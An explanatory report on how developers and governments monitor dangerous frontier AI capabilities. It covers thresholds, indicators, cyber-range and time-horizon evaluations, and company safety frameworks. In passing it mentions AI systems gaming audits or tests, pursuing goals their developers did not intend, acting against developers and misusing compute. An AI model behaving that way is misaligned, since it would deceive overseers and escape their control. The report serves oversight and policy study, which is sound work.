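# Monitoring potentially harmful AI capabilities: thresholds, indicators and verification

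## What monitoring a dangerous capability involves

Monitoring dangerous AI capabilities means finding out whether an AI model can do things that would materially help to cause severe harm, if possible before the model is widely available. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the three abilities that recur most often in developers' published concerns: helping people make biological weapons, attacking computer systems, and automating AI research. Since 2023, developers and governments have built up a shared approach in which they write down in advance what level of ability would call for stronger protection, test models against it, and sometimes change their plans because of the result.

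### Why developers have to look

Developers train a frontier model by feeding data to a very large network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") whenever the model makes a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model picks up patterns from the data during this process, without anyone coding them by hand, and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the training objective, but they don't choose every ability the model ends up with.

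Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, partly because general skills carry over to harmful tasks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. They had earlier given the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. This is Anthropic's account of its own training, and "not explicitly" leaves room for indirect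 training, since the company certainly wanted the model to program better. But a model that is better at repairing software flaws will tend to be better at exploiting them too.

A finished model can also have abilities that no one has noticed. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in intermediate steps could significantly improve its performance. Developers also keep adding training, tools and computing power to existing models, so evaluating a model once is not enough.

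### Capability, propensity, safeguard, risk

If a model, once given access and an instruction, can take over a company's computer network with no further human help, it has a dangerous capability, even if nobody ever uses it. Capability is different from propensity, which is how likely the model is to do something unasked, such as attacking the network when an employee only wanted a broken login page repaired. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm from the capability, such as training the model to refuse, limiting who may use it, or protecting its weights from theft. Risk is the likelihood and size of the harm itself. It depends on capability, propensity and safeguards, and also on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to attack networks and how well owners defend their networks.

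The risk from a model can change while its capability stays the same. If the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, the risk falls. If someone then steals the weights and removes the refusals, the risk rises sharply. If companies fix security flaws in their old software, the risk falls again, even though the model hasn't changed.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest a cautious rule, under which a model is treated as highly dangerous if it has capabilities sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developer did not intend. One practical reason to focus on capability is that a developer can test for it before release, but cannot know then who the users will be. However, a capability finding alone gives little indication of how much harm to expect.

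### The eight steps

Monitoring a dangerous capability involves eight steps, in order: describing a route to harm, setting a threshold, choosing indicators, testing, making a determination, disclosing the result, having it checked, and acting on it. A model that might carry out a network attack on its own can illustrate each step, with Mythos Preview as the real case where public evidence allows.

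The first step is to write a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about. In this case, a person of modest skill uses the AI model to attack a company. The model maps the network, finds a flaw, gets in, moves from machine to machine and takes control. Writing this out shows which stages an unaided attacker would find hard, and so which abilities are worth testing. The threat model also limits what testers can find later, because they seldom look for a route that nobody has thought of.

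The next step is to set a capability threshold, a level of the capability, stated in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards or another predetermined response. For example, the threshold might be "the model can take over a defended corporate network from start to finish without human help". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) gives a useful standard for the wording: several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold. It also recommends a lower buffer threshold that triggers action early, leaving a safety margin between the two. A developer could instead set a risk threshold, which limits the expected harm, or the probability of a stated harm, without specifying what the model can do.

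The threshold is stated in words, so testers choose indicators, which are measurable quantities that they take as evidence of how close a model is to the threshold. For the network attack, one indicator is the number of working exploits the model writes, and another is the number of stages of a simulated attack it completes. For a weapons threshold, the natural choice would be uplift, which is how much better people do at the task with the model than with the other means they have.

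The next step is the evaluation, the test or study that produces the number. Carlini and colleagues placed Mythos Preview in a sealed computing environment with a piece of software and its source code, asked it in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and let it work. Because the model was close to the maximum score on most of their older tests, they had it look for flaws that no one had yet reported. This also meant that it could not be repeating an answer from its training data. Among the flaws it found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. A tester who gave up after a handful of attempts could easily have missed the flaw. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model can give, through tools, prompting, further training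 and repeated attempts.

After the numbers are collected, someone makes a determination, the formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. The numbers are rarely enough to settle this. Writing exploits, for example, is one stage of a network attack, so whoever decides has to judge how much a model's ability to do it implies about the remaining stages. Anthropic had to make a similar judgment in another field with a later model, Mythos 5. It concluded that the model had reached the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and said the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

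The next step is disclosure. When Carlini and colleagues published, over 99% of the flaws in the affected software were still unrepaired, so a full account would have helped attackers. The team described a few cases and, for some of the others, published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company held exactly that text in April.

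A hash proves that someone has a text but shows very little about the model, so verification (checking by someone other than the claimant) needs more. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own evaluation on a simulated corporate network it had built. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. This supports the developer's claim of a jump in capability, and the test covers the whole attack, whereas the Firefox experiment covered one stage.

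The result does not show whether the model has crossed the illustrative threshold, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers conclude that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but they cannot say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. If the threshold had not included the word "defended", the same evidence would have suggested a breach, provided that three successes in ten are enough, which the threshold also does not specify.

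The last step is to act. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it first to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could repair important software before similar models spread. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the jump in exploit development as one of the primary reasons for this. In practice the steps overlap. Anthropic announced the restriction and the findings on the same day, without waiting for the institute to publish.

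### Who can see what

Four kinds of actor take part, and they do not look at the same evidence.

Developers can learn the most about their own models because they hold the weights, the training records, the earlier and smaller versions, and the version without safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues say there is no substitute for developers' internal testing, because outsiders can usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers. But developers cannot inspect a rival's model or foresee every use the public will find for their own.

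Government testing institutes can put several companies' models through the same test, as the AI Security Institute did with its simulated network. What they can learn about each model depends on the access they get. In 2023, the UK government said outside evaluators need enough time, permission to train the model further, and access to versions without safety measures, related models, and internal metrics. Without these, an evaluator may learn how the finished product behaves for an ordinary user but miss what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do.

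Independent assessors, who work outside both the developer and the government, face the same limit and have less authority. They bring specialist skill and a separate judgment, but they generally work with what the developer agrees to show them. An early example is ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit team that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release.

Regulators mostly see documents. Some laws now let them compel disclosure, which no assessor can do. But a regulator that reads a summary of a test is further from the model than anyone else involved in monitoring it. The UK government wrote of a "large information asymmetry" between the developers of frontier AI and those who oversee or use it.

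### Three founding texts

The cycle took shape within about a year. When Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal in May 2023, researchers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language, but very few tests addressed catastrophic risks. The team included academics, non-profit researchers and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly. They proposed testing models before, during and after training for dangerous capabilities and the propensity to use them, and using the results to make decisions about training, release and security. They also wanted outside audits, but admitted that few organisations could yet perform them. They advised developers to delay or pause training when results were "sufficiently concerning", but did not define that threshold.

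The UK government took up that question in October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It published a document describing nine processes for companies, none of them mandatory. The most relevant here is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets thresholds before it reaches them, commits to particular safeguards at each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The document calls these "risk thresholds" but links them to dangerous capabilities, and later texts are similarly imprecise.

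At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East publicly agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework, a document stating its thresholds, evaluations and promised responses. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them, and to monitor how close their models came to them. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or context, so two companies could both comply with frameworks that are not comparable.

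The companies promised much less on outside involvement. They would take input on thresholds from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and would explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing risks and adherence to the framework. A company could satisfy that last clause by saying that no outsiders took part. The commitments were voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025.

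### The interested party holds the evidence

All three texts give the developer the central role, with good reason, because it has the model, the records and the people who understand both. But it also has the most to lose from an unwelcome result, which may delay a launch, require expensive safeguards or give a competitor the lead. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that the pace of development can push them to put speed ahead of risk management. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a developer could also train a model to pass an outside audit, and compare this to Volkswagen fitting its cars with software that lowered emissions during tests.

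Developers do not always play down dangerous capabilities. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, keeping a strong product off the general market, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. These decisions may show good faith, but an alarming capability is also good advertising, so a developer may have an interest in overstating a result as well as in playing it down. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because the developer holds the records that would settle the question.

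Sharing test results and models with outsiders creates further risks. Shevlane and colleagues point out that early test results can tip off competitors, who may then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. The UK government warned that letting outside evaluators download a model makes theft or a leak more likely. Testers often learn the most from a version without safeguards, which is also the version most attractive to thieves.

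## How a capability threshold is defined

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, but they publish their capability thresholds in advance, so anyone can read what they have promised to look for. The wording of a threshold can determine whether a model meets it. Two companies worried about the same harm can test the same model and reach different conclusions because one wrote "novice" in its threshold and the other wrote "specialist".

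### From a route to harm to a sentence

To define a threshold for a route to harm, a developer has to decide who is acting, what they lack, which missing piece a model could supply, and how much help would be enough to matter.

Suppose the actors are a few people with undergraduate science degrees who want to make a known biological weapon. They can read the published research, but they have little laboratory experience and can't work out why a procedure fails. A model that could diagnose their mistakes would supply what they lack. If they were short of equipment or materials instead, good advice would help them much less, and the developer would need a different threshold. The hardest part is deciding how much additional help is too much and what to compare it with, since a textbook already gives some help.

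OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the "High" level in biology and chemistry as the point at which a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Counterfactual assistance is another name for uplift, and OpenAI measures it against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the one before, each might seem to add only a little, even after a series of models had given novices most of the help they needed.

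The definition of a threshold depends on the actor it assumes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons, where the actor is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs but no world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model reaches the threshold if it can fill that specialist's role throughout a project to develop a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model that teaches beginners very well might still be unable to teach this team anything.

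Some routes to harm never get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- People could not already cause the harm in the same way with existing tools.
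- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

In 2025 OpenAI left nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI outside the tracked group. It studies them as "research categories", which have no High or Critical levels. Requiring that a capability be measurable is reasonable, since nobody can apply a threshold without a test. But this requirement leaves even serious dangers without a threshold if nobody knows how to test for them.

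### The published thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026. In condensed form, a model reaches them when it does the following:

| Domain | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious catastrophic potential. CB-2: substitutes for scarce specialists in developing novel weapons |
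| Cyber | Automates complete operations against reasonably hardened targets; or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and writes working exploits without human intervention; or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | None |
| Automated AI research | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist; or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research |

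The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic pairs each threshold with the protections it plans and with stronger ones that it recommends to the whole industry. It has dropped its promise to meet the stronger ones regardless of what its rivals do.

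In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind defines capability levels for weapons and cyberattacks by whether a model gives enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Deciding whether a model has reached one of these levels therefore requires an estimate of risk. For AI research, the framework has one level for progress that accelerates substantially beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

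Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from scenarios, such as the complete takeover of a corporate network protected to best-practice standards. Its highest level applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. That version covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but has no threshold for automated AI research.

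### One model, different verdicts

The policies differ most on cyber. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although Anthropic held back Mythos Preview partly because of its ability to write exploits. That model would probably qualify for OpenAI's High level, which a model can reach just by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. It is much less clear whether it would meet Meta's network scenario, because the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated network without active defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical cyber threshold, yet the same model would not have met any cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview without a threshold, but outsiders could not have predicted from the policy when it would do so.

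In biology, small differences in wording can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 requires help with deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining it, whereas OpenAI's High level requires only help with creating one. A model that was useful in the laboratory but not for delivery would therefore reach High but arguably not CB-1. At the upper level, a model that ran laboratory equipment and produced a known, regulated pathogen without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level but not Anthropic's CB-2, which covers only novel weapons.

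Meta's threshold also depends on the word "uniquely". If another company has already released a model that enables an attack, a second model with the same ability does not uniquely enable it, so Meta could release a model that it would have had to hold back had it been first. The second release may add little danger, but this wording lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

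### Thresholds for automated AI research

A threshold is harder to define for AI research because the harm is indirect. Faster research could lead to all the other dangerous capabilities before developers and governments are ready for them.

Anthropic uses two tests, either of which is enough. A model passes the first if it could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without them. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

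Doubling the rate of progress is a harder condition to meet than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, for a 9-fold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the productivity of researchers does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

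OpenAI's Critical level requires a larger speed-up than Anthropic's pace test, with a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If automation made progress three times as fast, a company would meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's. A company could also reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Anthropic's test. This could happen if other sources of progress stopped contributing and AI tools only kept the overall pace steady. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it would not count this as a crossing, but the same tools might well be worth an extra engineer to every researcher, which is OpenAI's test for High.

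The words "or expect" mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold. In the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. One day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. This means that a company can cross the threshold before any of its models does, so the pace test is about the company's research as a whole.

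*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day expert workshop where 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking reached general agreement on two thresholds. The workshop separated the two ideas that Anthropic combines.

The workshop's threshold for automation is the point where AI agents do most of a developer's internal research and engineering. A developer has reached it if giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, but managers could estimate both losses, which is easier than agreeing on what "most research" means.

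AI agents cross the threshold for acceleration when they can bring AI systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and little human help. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues define "little compute" as less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training at the time. Very few organisations could afford a hundred frontier training runs, so this condition is easier to satisfy than the phrase suggests. The human help must be no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI agents may never cross this threshold if better software alone does not bring rapid gains.

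A developer could reach the automation threshold without reaching the acceleration threshold, and the workshop recommended different preparations for each. Before agents do most of the research, people should still understand how the company trains and tests its systems and be able to detect agents misusing computing power. Before agents can dramatically accelerate dangerous capabilities, the company should be ready to disclose new risks to its government quickly and to protect its software from very well-resourced thieves. The participants described their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and companies are not required to follow them.

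### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit expected harm directly.

Suppose that 100 groups a year try to carry out a certain attack, that 0.1% of attempts succeed, and that each success kills 10,000 people. A new model raises the success rate to 0.5%. The expected number of deaths a year is the product of the three figures:

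- Without the model: 100 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 1,000
- With the model: 100 × 0.005 × 10,000 = 5,000

These figures are averages. In most years nobody would die, but a successful attack would happen about once every two years instead of once every ten.

A risk threshold might forbid any model that adds more than 500 expected deaths a year. A model that adds 4,000 would fail. If refusals and monitoring reduced the success rate to 0.14%, the same model would add only 400 expected deaths and pass, although its underlying capability would be unchanged. It would still exceed a capability threshold such as "significantly helps novices carry out the attack", and the developer would have to show separately that the safeguards were adequate.

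The risk threshold deals directly with what people care about, but nobody knows the inputs well. Groups that plan attacks hide them, and abandoned attempts may leave no trace, so the number of attempts is uncertain. Known successes are too few to give a reliable success rate. A successful attack could kill almost no one or cause an epidemic, and the average number of deaths depends heavily on rare, very bad cases. Researchers can study the change in success rate with experiments on harmless substitute tasks, but they still have to guess how the results apply to determined people attempting a real attack. If the number of attempts, the success rates and the deaths per success could each be ten times too high or too low, the estimated 4,000 added deaths could be anything from 4 to 4 million.

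For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, the level of risk it considers acceptable, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions. They think that regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates become more reliable.

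This division of labour is reasonable, but it still involves guesswork. A company that treats help to novices as dangerous has already made assumptions about how many novices would try to cause harm and how much they would do. If it publishes only the capability threshold, nobody else can examine those assumptions.

### Training compute as a screen

Testing every model for every danger would be expensive, so lawmakers use the number of arithmetic operations in training to pick out the models that deserve attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

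A common rule of thumb for estimating training operations is to multiply the model's number of weights by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. For example, training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

A developer can make this calculation before training starts, without running dangerous tests or judging what counts as "meaningful" help. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. But the number of operations is a poor measure of any particular capability, and it gets worse with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. An equally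 capable model would then fall below both thresholds.

Developers also have ways to improve a model that need relatively little training. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. Developers can also give a model better tools and more time to work on a problem, or train a small model on a large model's answers. Training compute can also overstate a model's abilities, since a very large general model may be worse at a biological design task than a small one trained on biological data. A compute threshold is therefore useful for deciding which models to test first, but it cannot replace the tests. Regulators also need another way to identify small models with dangerous abilities.

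### How reviewers scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them, and governs the process.

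The twelve companies scored low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting existing practices. The gap between the median and the score from combining the best practices was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%.

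One of the weakest points was risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining it, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but that an implied tolerance is difficult for outsiders to scrutinise. It is also harder to notice when the company relaxes its standards.

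Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Their plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developers mostly described open research questions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

The scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field when it is compared with industries that have had decades of practice. Their criteria follow an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study, and another team might have weighted them differently. They also scored whether a company had written down a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. Anthropic has completely rewritten its policy since the study.

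### Room to learn and room to reinterpret

Companies have some good reasons for leaving thresholds loose. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt to new environments. A year later, the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had originally described, did not call for stronger safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because evaluation methods were not precise enough to support one.

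Specific rules can get in the way of good testing. Anthropic (2026) describes replacing an autonomy test named in its 2023 policy with one it considered stronger. Under one reading of that policy, it should have amended the text before making the change. Anthropic now argues that nobody can specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

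But the same looseness lets a company reinterpret a threshold when a model gets close to it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold as then worded, but said the assessments needed to rule this out were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. In April it reworded the new threshold, because readers could take it to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In July it reworded the threshold again to exclude the case where AI tools only keep progress steady, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

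Anthropic published its reasons for each change, and the July wording did not stop it from declaring the threshold met in November, so it would be unfair to call the changes simple evasion. But Anthropic was redefining a threshold that would burden it if crossed. Stelling and colleagues found that revisions at some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

OpenAI's framework raises similar concerns. The 2023 version had four levels, and the 2025 version dropped Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a forum essay, argues that the lower levels were useful for comparing the dangers of different models, even though they did not delay releases. Another essay, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concludes that the 2025 text is a weak commitment and identifies the cyber thresholds as a particular concern. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting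 the framework again as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The UK government's 2023 standard, that informed observers should reach the same verdict, is a good way to judge these texts. Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "reasonably hardened" make agreement unlikely in close cases, where it matters. The argument for flexibility is much stronger for tests than for thresholds. Developers should be free to replace tests, which go out of date as models improve. A threshold for how much help to a weapon-maker is too much does not go out of date in the same way, and a company could keep its wording unchanged at least until it has judged the models it is already training.

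## What is measured: the main indicators

No test can show directly that a model "gives novices meaningful help" or "automates complete operations", so testers measure something simpler and infer from the result whether the model has reached the threshold. They might measure a quiz score, the number of stages completed in a practice attack, the length of job a model can finish, or the share of novices who succeed in a laboratory. The indicators that are easiest to measure are usually the furthest from the harm itself, and the strongest models already score too high on several of them for the results to be informative.

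### Question sets

A question set is a fixed list of questions that testers put to a model. They mark the answers against a key and report the percentage correct, usually next to the score of human specialists. In biology, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench cover factual knowledge and short problems that a scientist might solve at a desk. A developer can cheaply run the same set on every version of a model it trains and compare the scores.

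Question sets don't stay useful for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes evaluations that were intended to be challenging for years but are saturated in months, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. More practical tests also become saturated. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Testers can't use a saturated test to measure how far a model's ability exceeds the top of the scale.

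A high score also shows only that a model has knowledge, not that a person could use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions, often in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, may miss an error in the answer, and may lack the manual skill to follow a correct one. Leading models already outperform experts on several biology question sets, which is good evidence that they have much of the relevant knowledge, but OpenAI's High level concerns what a beginner could do with it.

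### Simulated attacks

Cyber capabilities are easier to test directly, because the model can carry out an attack on a network built for the purpose. The simplest exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model breaks into a deliberately flawed system and retrieves hidden text. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each challenge tests a particular skill in isolation, but a real attacker has to combine many over hours or days.

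An attack range tests the whole sequence of an attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one such range, AISI's simulated corporate network "The Last Ones". The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, using a standard set of security-testing tools. To do this, it must map the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs operate. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress.

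Partial credit made the range informative before any model could finish it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, half of the total, but a pass-or-fail rule would have scored it and every other model before Mythos Preview at zero.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to put much weight on the difference between three and six. But the later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that capability can jump sharply without a new model release.

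Neither range has active defenders, so a completed run is only weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold that mentions "hardened" targets. The results also depend on the token budget. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and their performance was still improving at that limit.

Models can now finish both ranges, so the ranges are becoming less useful for comparing the best models. AISI is developing harder versions that include monitoring, intrusion detection software on individual machines, and defenders who respond during the attack.

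### Time horizons

Test scores are hard to compare when one is a percentage and another is a number of steps. A time horizon puts many tasks on a common scale by measuring each one by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR, the non-profit that tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to complete most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to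 the model's results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. On this scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The model's chance of success is then:

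- 80% on a 30-minute task: 1 / (1 + 0.25)
- 50% on a two-hour task: 1 / (1 + 1)
- 20% on an eight-hour task: 1 / (1 + 4)

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Which one matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can easily try many times may accept a 50% chance of success, while a company that hands its research to AI agents would probably want a much higher chance.

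A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

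The estimated time horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines other kinds of work, where horizons can be very different. A long horizon in software therefore shows little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

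METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them; the times for the others are estimates. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest task lengths in the suite, and a few failures can move it a long way. Understanding AI gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's estimate ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

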